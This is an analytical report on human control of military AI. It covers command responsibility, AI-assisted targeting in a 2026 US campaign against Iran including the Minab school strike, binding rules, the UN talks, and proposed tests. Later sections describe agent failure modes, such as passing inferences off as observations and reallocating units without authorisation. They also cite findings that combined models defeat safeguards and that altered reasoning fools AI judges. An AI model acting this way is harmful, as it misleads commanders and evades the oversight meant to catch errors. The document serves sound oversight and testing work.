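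The first is a relationship in which a superior has "effective control" over a subordinate, meaning the material ability to prevent or repress crimes, or to refer them to the competent authorities. In 2016 the trial judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, listed signs of such control, including the power to issue orders and have them obeyed, to discipline and replace people, and to send forces into combat and withdraw them. Appeal judges later overturned Bemba's conviction. The test concerns actual power, so a grant of OPCON may be evidence of effective control but does not prove it.

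The second element is knowledge. The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda required that a superior knew of the crimes or had reason to know. The International Criminal Court requires only that a military commander should have known. It requires that a civilian superior either knew or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes. These standards could be hard to apply to software, since commanders often lack technical expertise, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out.

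The third element is a failure to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, repress them or report them for investigation.

### Does the doctrine cover a machine's errors?

Spadaro concludes that a machine cannot take a subordinate's place under the doctrine of command responsibility, which concerns relationships between people. A commander can withdraw a weapon but cannot discipline it or send it for trial, and so could never fulfil the duty to punish. The doctrine also requires an underlying crime, committed with the required state of mind. If a munition hits a school bus by mistake, there may be no such crime.

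Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, take the opposite view. According to Spadaro, they argue that a commander's power to redirect, limit or withdraw an autonomous weapon resembles the power to direct soldiers. They also think a prohibited act is enough, even if the one who commits it has no guilty mind. Scholars have argued that a superior can still be liable when a soldier escapes punishment because of diminished mental capacity.

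Spadaro answers that commanders have similar powers over all their weapons. Soldiers are also incapable of forming criminal intent only in exceptional cases, whereas machines can never form it. This is the more convincing reading of current law.

People who use the machine can still commit crimes. If an operator deliberately aimed a munition at a market, a superior who knew and did nothing could be liable in the usual way. According to Crootof's *War Torts* (2016), accidents can leave the accountability gap that Amoroso and Tamburrini described, unless someone acted recklessly. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects to this argument by comparing such accidents with human mistakes, as described in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to his work.

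Miller instead uses command responsibility to measure how much control a commander needs. A commander must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate anything unexpected. If an anti-tank weapon raises slightly more false alarms than a human would, the commander might restrict it to empty stretches of road behind roadblocks and leave the towns to helicopter crews. If it made far fewer mistakes than people, using it might itself be a way to protect civilians.

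These are sensible requirements even if no court could enforce them through command responsibility. But Miller also says that commanders could be criminally liable for failing to investigate a weapon's errors and prevent more. On Spadaro's reading, command responsibility could not support that charge unless a human subordinate had committed a crime. A prosecutor would instead need to show that the commander's own decision to use the weapon again was criminal.

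Miller accepts that nobody may be liable for a weapon's first error if it was unforeseeable, as when a guided bomb goes astray, but argues that any later error is foreseeable. Software complicates this argument because it might mistake a tractor for a tank in snow and later a bus for a tank in fog. Whether the second error was foreseeable depends on how broadly investigators described the first, and a new version of the software could introduce new errors. Miller therefore wants AI whose decisions investigators can explain. If they can't, he thinks commanders would probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

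### A British proposal to replace the term

*If not command and control, then what?* (DCDC, 2024), a note from the British defence ministry's concepts and doctrine centre, questions whether "command and control" is still the right general term. It proposes an "Operations Coordination Approach", in which traditional command and control would cover only the forces a commander can actually direct. Outside those forces, the commander would coordinate with allies, civilian agencies, companies, and the owners of space and cyber assets.

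The note's reasons concern people and organisations that do not take the commander's orders, and it does not argue that machines need a new vocabulary. An armed drone fits its scheme poorly. Unlike an aid agency, a drone has no interests to negotiate over, but it may still do something the commander did not want. DCDC also acknowledges that command and control has a defined legal meaning in the military. That is a good reason to keep the term for weapons, because a commander who "coordinated" with a drone might find it easier to deny responsibility for it.

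### Mixed units of soldiers and machines

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe two ways armies already check whether subordinates have understood an order. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission, the intent and their tasks. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they will carry out those tasks, including routes, risks and timing. At Nasiriyah in 2003, Marine units and aircrews relied on radio without direct briefings, and in the confusion an American A-10 attacked a Marine unit.

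A machine might pass the first check without understanding much. The fictional evacuation vehicle repeated its orders correctly, and a language model can paraphrase almost any order. A detailed plan is a better test because it shows how the machine interpreted the order. The commander should also ask about cases the order leaves out. Asking "What will you do if I don't answer?" would have exposed the gap in the evacuation order before the vehicle left.

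Soldiers can misread machines too. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a software quirk, while the soldiers conclude it has grown attached to him. A platoon that believes its vehicle is loyal might wrongly count on it to come back under fire. Spadaro cites a study in which Dutch defence personnel attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator.

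The commander's own abilities may also suffer. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that officers develop judgement by practising it and lose it when they habitually defer to software. They cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. They also fear that headquarters using similar models will miss the same deceptions.

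Mission command is vulnerable at the commander's level, because a machine that faithfully follows its commander's intent will also carry out any flaws in that intent. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want officers to write down their reasoning and practise challenging recommendations.

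## The five functions in the 2026 war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026 alongside Israeli attacks. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the US military used AI more in this war than in any earlier one. That makes the war the fullest case so far for examining the five functions in a headquarters that relies on AI. The Pentagon has published strike totals and general statements about its tools, but most of the detail comes from officials who spoke anonymously. NATO did not run the campaign, so its doctrine did not bind American commanders, but it can serve as a standard for assessing what they did.

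### How fast the campaign moved

The attack began at 1:15 a.m. and hit more than 1,000 sites in its first 24 hours, according to U.S. Central Command figures relayed by WHMI, an American radio station. After ten days the command put the total at more than 5,000 targets, according to Mobility Engineering's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days and puts the opening tempo at more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

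These totals imply about 440 targets a day from the second day to the tenth, and fewer than 300 strikes a day after that. The averages are rough because one target may take several strikes. They also don't show peaks; at a press conference on 10 March, officials were promising the most intense day yet. The first day still stands out, but staffs had probably prepared many of its targets before the war, so the average time per strike matters less than the time Central Command had between receiving the order to attack and the first launch.

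### Maven and the models inside it

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to detect and identify objects in images and video automatically, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Maven Smart System is the larger platform, built by Palantir, that combines satellite images, sensor data and other intelligence on one screen. A component called the Artificial Intelligence Platform uses large language models to let users question the data in ordinary language, according to The Soufan Center (2026), an American security research group.

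According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, officers can use Maven to plan a mission, nominate targets, find a weapon within reach, send the order to strike and assess the damage. One platform can therefore support nearly every phase of the targeting cycle. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated part of this in a Palantir video in March by moving a detected object into a "workflow" for commanders to consider. He said that people had previously done this by moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

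Claude was one part of this platform. Defense One (2026) warned against accounts that treat Claude as Central Command's targeting system. No official has published a list of the models that ran in Maven during the campaign. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, confirmed the use of advanced AI tools but did not name them. Reuters cited a source for Claude's use, but its precise function is classified, according to HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict*.

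Claude was probably the only frontier model on the Pentagon's most highly classified networks throughout the 38 days of strikes, which ended in early April. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon had authorised only one supplier of frontier models for those networks until 1 May, when it added seven more following its dispute with Anthropic. Less is known about the older image-recognition models, which may have mattered more for finding objects.

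Evidence from Maven's earlier use comes mostly from exercises. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps spent several years adapting the system to its targeting procedures. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the corps could match the efficiency of one with more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison measures labour saved, not how many of the targets were correct. Staff can also stop an exercise to fix a procedure, which Central Command could not easily do during its opening attack.

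### Planning and direction

The best-documented planning decision was the political one to open the war with an overwhelming air assault. Officials involved in a Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that the Trump administration ordered the assault and that this shortened the time available to finalise targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The officials also pointed to cuts in the staff who work on protecting civilians.

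In NATO's planning sequence, planners would identify the time needed to check targets as one of the limits during mission analysis. If a staff could properly review only 600 targets before the deadline, planners should tell the commander that 400 of the targets in an opening attack on 1,000 would get weaker checks. The commander could then shrink the attack, delay it or accept the risk. It is not publicly known whether anyone at Central Command made such a calculation or warned the administration.

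Software's role in planning is even less clear. According to Defense One, The Washington Post reported that AI tools were helping to plan bombing missions. Cooper said the tools could complete in seconds processes that once took hours or days, but those processes could be anything from calculating fuel to drafting a whole course of action.

On direction, Cooper said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Lyngaas reported that Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Both statements concern the approval of a strike, and no public evidence contradicts them.

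Direction also includes the limits a commander sets beforehand. The rules of engagement for the campaign are not public, nor is the list of officers who could approve an attack. It is also unknown whether Cooper's guidance told reviewers what to check when the software nominated a target. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) cites Hegseth's scorn for "stupid rules of engagement" as a sign of loose limits, but the remark does not establish what the orders allowed.

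### Prioritisation

More is known about Maven's part in prioritisation than in any other function, although accounts differ. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Central Command's spokesman had described AI more modestly, as a tool for screening data. Different teams may have used the software differently. The difference matters because screening helps analysts develop a target, whereas ranking targets and matching them to weapons comes close to drafting the commander's order.

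How many targets came from software is also uncertain. The Washington Post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven with Claude "suggested hundreds of targets" and supplied coordinates. Kane and Chaudhry, who cite the Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces also struck roughly 1,000 sites that day, so the number of targets generated may have been confused with the number struck. Some of those sites had probably been on American target lists for years.

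Neither figure shows how much influence the software had unless the number of nominations that people rejected is also known. If Maven proposed 800 targets and officers removed 300, they were using its ranking as a draft. If they removed only three, either the proposals were excellent or the review was superficial, and someone would have to check a sample of the targets to find out which. The weights behind the ranking are not public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether the program favoured important targets, urgent ones or those with the most data.

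### Synchronisation and deconfliction

The opening attack combined B-2 bombers, three types of combat aircraft, electronic warfare planes, early-warning aircraft and sea-launched missiles. Central Command also used low-cost one-way attack drones in combat for the first time. American forces had to coordinate all this with Israel while Patriot and other missile defences protected the region. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of senior officials. This would have been harder if the first explosions had given them time to scatter. The result suggests good synchronisation, though good intelligence and surprise could also explain much of it.

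No public account shows that AI set the timetable. Maven can send strike orders, but that does not mean Central Command used it to do so, or that the software worked out which attack should come first. The air tasking orders would settle this, but they remain secret.

Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March, the clearest known failure of deconfliction in the war. The incident shows that keeping friendly forces apart was difficult, but nothing public connects it to Maven. Nobody outside the two militaries knows how many near misses occurred, or whether software prevented any. An assessor would therefore have to leave Maven's effect on deconfliction unrated.

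### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Reported deaths vary. Bloomberg reported that 123 children were killed. A UN-backed fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). American news reports in March gave a total of about 175, mostly children, while Iranian state media counted at least 168 children. The figures differ partly because some cover only children, but the counts of 123 and at least 168 children cannot both be correct.

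President Trump initially blamed Iran. In March the New York Times reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that American forces were responsible and had made a targeting mistake while attacking an adjacent base. The fullest later account, from Bloomberg, draws on officials involved in the inquiry. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, so the public knows its findings only second-hand.

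According to those officials, the error began with the outdated database entry that listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed changes to the site, including a playground and sports markings. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but entered them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The people who prepared the strike never received the warning, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Earlier reporting had left open whether analysts missed the changes or failed to record them.

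Human reviewers then missed the old entry. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Both accounts could be true. Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it while the staff wrongly assumed that it was checking the age of the intelligence. Suppose reviewers catch 80 per cent of outdated entries when they look for them. If they skip half of the entries because they think the software has already checked them, they catch only 40 per cent, and three times as many remain. A gap in direction, where nobody makes clear whose job it is to check, is enough to cause this failure even if the program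 produces no false output.

The evidence that Maven chose the school is much weaker. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that the system recommended the site, but Hindustan Times and The New Indian Express retell the same investigation without mentioning such a recommendation. The New Indian Express adds that the available reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This opinion fits the official position.

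If Maven did recommend the site, it may simply have repeated the classification in the database. It would still matter whether Maven moved the site up the list, because without a high ranking the force might have left it for a later day, after another review.

The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, one in Minab and another that killed 22 people in Lamerd. Its report is not binding, and the US government denies the charge. The finding concerns legal responsibility and does not establish whether a person or a program first proposed either target.

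The record on Minab is incomplete, but if the reported findings are accurate, the strike failed NATO's test of positive identification, even though correct information about the building's function existed elsewhere in the American intelligence system. That would be a failure of target development and validation, however much AI contributed to it.

### The military's case for the system

Defenders of Maven can also cite Minab. The 2019 warning was lost because two systems were not connected, and Maven's main purpose is to connect separate sources. Under the older arrangement that Stanley described, people had to carry information between eight or nine systems and had many chances to lose or miscopy it. A platform that had received the analyst's note, the new satellite images and the old database entry could have shown every reviewer the contradiction.

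After the attack came to light, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets, look for reasons to disqualify them and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, according to a source cited by Bloomberg. This supports the view that AI could prevent errors like the one at Minab. But no test results for the tools are public, and the tools cannot use a warning stored in a database they do not search.

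Speed is the other part of the defence. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that AI is greatly increasing the pace at which commanders and their staffs must work through decisions. The side that observes and decides faster has an advantage, most clearly against targets such as mobile missile launchers. A crew that finds a launcher in two minutes may destroy it before it fires at a city, but after two hours the launcher may have moved. Speed helps much less against a building that has stood in the same place for decades, because another hour of checking would usually make little difference.

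Nobody has published a count of the wrong targets among the 13,000 strikes, and the UN-backed mission examined only two strikes. Supporters might cite the small number of known errors, but it cannot yet support an error rate. The same lack of data prevents critics from showing, from Minab alone, that AI made the campaign more dangerous to civilians than one planned by hand. That would require comparing it with a similar campaign run under the older procedures, at the same pace and with the same rules.

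The claim that humans made the decisions is accurate as far as anyone can tell, and it matters legally because commanders remain responsible for the strikes they approve. It is a weaker defence of the review process, because someone presumably approved the attack on the school too.

### What Congress asked and what auditors found

In March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target, whether a person had verified the target, and at what point people reviewed AI output. In late October EconoTimes still described AI's role as unresolved. Mehr News Agency, an Iranian state outlet, quoted a US senator in *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* as saying that there was no reason to believe AI had been involved in targeting, but that she needed to know for a fact. Her first claim is hard to reconcile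 with senior officials' earlier statements about Maven, which suggests that the Pentagon has formally confirmed little.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, held the hearing on 16 September. According to the official page for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, its purpose was to examine accountability, the protection of civilians and gaps in the rules for military AI in general. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The witness list included no Pentagon official or Palantir representative.

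Oliverio reported that witnesses at the hearing argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The written record included an ICRC submission, a UN resolution and press investigations of AI in Gaza and Ukraine. The hearing is useful evidence of the risks that concern outside experts, but weaker evidence of what happened in the campaign, because none of the witnesses was there to explain how Central Command reviewed its targets.

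The GAO report of 14 October is more concrete, though the GAO did not investigate the war. The report concerns "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy so that the force can adopt it faster. The GAO counted 378 reported uses of AI across the department as of February 2026. That month, the division that supports the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were still incomplete. A council meant to help parts of the department solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

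The auditors also surveyed ten projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. Most had at least begun to follow the department's six Responsible AI tenets, and some were still at an early stage. But according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The tenets come from a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction.

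The Pentagon's January strategy also changed the Responsible AI programme, requiring it to use models free from supplier usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. The department and Anthropic fell out over this issue, which has little to do with whether a reviewer understands what the software checks.

The department agreed with both of the GAO's recommendations, to write a charter for the council and to address the staffing needs, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026). But its officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being restructured.

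The division does not approve targets, and the GAO did not connect the seven empty posts to the deaths in Minab, so it would be wrong to infer that the vacancies caused them. But similar work was left undone in both cases. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limitations, and the Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence apparently misunderstood one of its limitations.

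### Records an assessor would need

An assessor can use public evidence to establish the campaign's approximate tempo, Maven's use in ranking targets and, provisionally, how an old record led to the attack on the school. Judging the quality of control over the other strikes would require at least the following records, most of which are probably classified.

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
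| Target folders, with the date and author of each change | What reviewers could see, and when someone last confirmed the target's function |
| Maven's logs and the model versions in use | Whether software proposed a target, how high it ranked it and which data it used |
| Review times and approval logs | Who approved each target, with what authority and after how long |
| Rejected nominations, with reasons | Whether reviewers corrected the software or mostly accepted its output |
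| Planning estimates and rules of engagement | Whether anyone warned that time was short, and which limits commanders set |
| Air tasking and airspace control orders, with later changes | Who synchronised the attacks, and how changes reached other units |

The assessor would have to read these records together. A log might show that an officer approved a target 25 seconds after it appeared on screen. That would be alarming for a newly detected lorry, but acceptable for an air base the same officer had studied for an hour the day before. For the school, the folder's history could show whether anyone looked at a recent image in the final review, and Maven's log could show whether the program displayed the age of the intelligence.

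A review did this kind of reconstruction after an American drone strike killed civilians in Kabul in 2021. It worked out what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed, as War on the Rocks recalls. Reviewers can question analysts about their reasoning, but with a program they depend on what it recorded at the time, and those records may not exist. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) says that when the department was asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it could not determine whether it had used AI.

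## Turning the functions into requirements and tests

An assessor with every record from the Iran campaign still could not decide whether a headquarters had failed unless somebody had defined failure beforehand, which doctrine seldom does. NATO tells commanders to understand the biases their tools may introduce, but a commander could claim to have done so after a one-hour briefing or a month of trials. A testable version would name something an outsider can observe. For example, the staff might have to predict whether the software will read each of 40 images correctly, and the force would not use the software until the staff got at least 36 predictions right.

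A few doctrinal rules are already specific enough to test. For example, a joint headquarters that spends 30 of the 72 available hours on its own plan has exceeded the 24 hours allowed by NATO's one-third rule. Such rules are rare, so anyone who wants to hold AI to the five functions has to write most of the tests.

### Existing army practice

Madison and colleagues take six characteristics of human control from a framework by Boutin and Woodcock and match them to what U.S. Army headquarters already do. People should understand how a system works, and commanders already check understanding by having subordinates brief their plans back. People should be able to monitor the system's reliability, as staffs do with reconnaissance reports, after-action reviews and a shared picture of the battlefield. They should give it precise objectives and restrictions, which orders and task timetables already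 contain. They should confirm that it is usable, as command posts do in exercises against a live opponent who is free to improvise. There should also be explicit rules for its use and room for legal judgement. Military lawyers already review the rules of engagement, and the army teaches its staffs the law of armed conflict.

Madison and colleagues conclude that these practices give commanders an acceptable, though not absolute, level of control. One of their own examples shows that a test must do more than check whether the practices exist. In 2015, American forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. American units routinely have rules of engagement and lawyers to review them, so the force would have passed such a check, but it did not follow the rules correctly or positively identify the target. A better test would measure what a practice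 achieves, such as how many planted misunderstandings a back brief reveals.

### Testing AI agents in a headquarters

The most detailed attempt so far is *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026), which examines what could justify promises of "rigorous testing" like the one the Pentagon made for Agent Network. It presents the answer as an assurance case, which consists of a claim about what must hold, evidence, and an argument for why evidence from a test applies to the system in the field.

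One study, based on a review of 240 testing practices from 26 mostly American, British and NATO documents and interviews with about a dozen experts, concluded that the argument from test results to later behavior is the weak part. Testers can try a conventional program on a sample of inputs and expect it to behave the same way next month. An AI agent chooses its own sources, remembers earlier sessions and passes tasks to other agents, so after a month it may behave differently from how it did in testing, even if nobody has updated the software.

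Richard and colleagues judge command and control by eight criteria:

- Information quality: the operational picture is accurate, complete and relevant.
- Situational awareness: the commander's grasp of events is accurate and current.
- Understanding: the commander interprets their implications correctly.
- Shared awareness: shifts, levels of command and allies have a consistent picture.
- Decision quality: decisions are appropriate and correct.
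- Decision timeliness: they come in time.
- Synchronisation: the force coordinates its actions and resources.
- Calibrated trust and oversight: operators rely on the system as much as its performance deserves, and can override it.

Synchronisation is the only criterion that is also one of the five functions. Planning, direction and prioritisation fall mostly under the two criteria for decisions, and deconfliction has no criterion of its own. Half of the criteria concern what people know, which the five functions leave out. Testing against these would reveal, for example, that a headquarters had issued a well-timed plan based on day-old information.

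Five fictional scenarios show how agents could undermine the criteria. The methods in the last column of the table come from the same paper.

| Scenario | What could go wrong | A test or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| An agent maintains a naval task group's picture of the sea | It passes its own inferences to the next watch as if they were observations | Change the contents of its memory, keep everything else fixed and compare its behaviour |
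| An agent drafts campaign plans with three specialised agents | The supply, strike and reconnaissance plans are each valid but assume different timelines | Test the whole group of agents as well as each one |
| An agent passes priorities between levels of command | It misreads the commander's intent, and every level below acts on the mistake | Plant known errors at the handovers and trace how far they spread |
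| Allied countries' agents feed a coalition agent | A new member joins, and the tested arrangement no longer exists | Reopen the assurance case when the membership changes |
| An agent reallocates units | It moves the unit protecting the main attack an hour before that attack begins | Block certain kinds of action until a person authorises them |

Richard and colleagues propose ten narrow claims that testers might be able to support, such as that an agent is fit for a limited role in a stated context, or that testers can tell a real change in its behaviour from ordinary variation. To measure that variation, testers would run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. They could also keep a frozen copy of the certified agent, give it some of the live agent's inputs and check whether the two come to behave differently over time. And they would examine each step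 the agent took, since it can take an unsafe action and still produce an acceptable final plan.

Some of the evidence they cite shows that testing each model alone can miss risks. In one experiment, two AI models each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of malicious requests when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time. Using another model to mark the results is also risky. When researchers altered an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, the AI judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90 per cent.

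The paper sets out a research programme more than a finished test. Its conclusions come from public documents and reasoning about agents, without trials on a military system, and many of the methods are untested in command and control. It sets no pass marks because Richard and colleagues leave the authority that fields the system to decide what is acceptable. They also do not assess human supervision, which they call the largest gap. They usefully suggest that forces record how often operators reject a recommendation, and why, because when people approve nearly everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision.

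### What binding rules already require

The law of armed conflict requires feasible precautions in every attack, with or without AI. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires the protocol's parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Neither rule sets an acceptable error rate, and a government might decide that it does not have to review software for ranking targets.

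The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a revision of the directive first issued in 2012. It binds the department but is not a statute. The directive requires "appropriate" human judgement, and it also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and geographical area that its commander and operators intended. If the weapon can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. A weapon can clearly fail this requirement. For example, a munition sent to search one valley until 04:00 fails if it is still attacking at 04:10.

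The directive does not specify how long a search may last or how large an area it may cover. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. An official told the outlet that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

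The directive's scope is a bigger problem for headquarters software. It governs autonomy in weapon systems, so it may not cover a separate program that ranks targets for a staff. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring such software under the rules, but officials would have to decide where the chain begins.

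On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, and commanders at every level remain personally accountable. The deadline fell on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. Annual revision could help the rules keep up with the software, but it could also loosen them a little each year, and outsiders would struggle to tell what had changed in practice.

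Britain's rules on dependable AI are in JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024. It puts into practice the ministry's five ethical principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. It also requires major defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. The directive covers AI across defence, so a target-ranking program is less likely to fall outside it than outside the American rule. But it mostly concerns who must assess and manage the risks, and lets the people responsible for each system set the required level of performance.

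### The UN talks and the order of two words

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a text. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding.

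The experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked delegates earlier in 2025 whether people could exercise such control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target, and which factors should determine how much control is enough. A tester would need an answer to the second question.

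In *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the draft imposed duties regarding human control but did not clearly ban weapons that lack it. It also objected that the drafters had deleted a clause requiring a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. "Adequately" is vague, but engineers can at least measure how predictable a weapon is.

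Several delegations wanted the phrase about judgement and control, or the stricter "meaningful human control", to apply throughout a weapon's life. The United States opposed both. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that in March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

The last session began on 31 August, with 30 hours of meetings to settle the text. A campaigner who attended describes it in *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a report in South Korea's OhmyNews. The United States now accepted the word "control" but wanted it first, as "control and human judgment". Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea agreed. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China wanted to keep judgment first. According to an automatic UN transcript, Greece preferred the original wording but could accept the new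 one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

Egypt's delegate explained that the order might matter because, if control came first, a government could claim to comply by fitting a machine with a safety device. The reversed order stayed, but Ireland and Norway secured an extra sentence under which people must judge what measures the law requires and carry them out, however they exercise control.

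The final report of the UN talks affirms that the law requires human control and judgement, but it omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as Human Rights Watch notes in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. According to another UN transcript, a delegate supported a reference to realistic simulations during the talks, arguing that tests should reflect the unpredictability of combat.

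In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (NetNewsLedger, 2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed that the convention's November conference begin negotiating a binding agreement. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (Yeni Şafak) reports that the conference agreed on 21 November to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The experts have two years and may recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026). Governments are unlikely to agree on an error rate by 2028, given that they argued for days over the order of two words.

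### One test for each function

Armed forces that want firmer tests will therefore have to write their own for now. The table below gives one possible set, with some methods borrowed from Richard and colleagues. In this set, compliance with the law is a separate condition that every system must meet.

| Function | Question to ask | Evidence needed | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
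| Planning | Does the system stay within the plan's purpose and assumptions? | A written list of approved tasks, areas and conditions, and trials with cases outside it | The system acts on an outside case without flagging it |
| Direction | Does it follow the commander's limits after they change? | Orders that change during a trial, and logs from every linked system | An order that the commander has cancelled still affects the output |
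| Prioritisation | Can people find and correct a bad ranking? | Planted errors, review times, rejection rates and a sample of entries below the cutoff | Reviewers miss more errors than the agreed limit |
| Synchronisation | Do actions that depend on each other stay together? | Trials of the complete plan with every contributing system running | Linked actions rest on different times or assumptions more often than the limit allows |
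| Deconfliction | Does it keep friendly forces safe when information is old or missing? | Trials with cut links and delayed positions, and a drill with the independent backup | The system presents an old position as current, or the backup fails to keep forces apart |

### A target-ranking program on trial

Suppose a program ranks 800 possible targets a day and sends the top 200 to a headquarters, where eight reviewers are on duty at any time. Before a ten-day exercise, the commander sets a pass mark for each function. The exercise staff then plant test cases in the data without telling the reviewers which cases are tests.

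| Function | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Flag all 30 planted targets outside the approved area or categories | 30 flagged | Pass |
| Direction | Keep 12 bridges off the list after the commander removes them | 3 return after a shift change | Fail |
| Prioritisation | Reviewers catch at least 54 of 60 planted errors | 45 caught | Fail |
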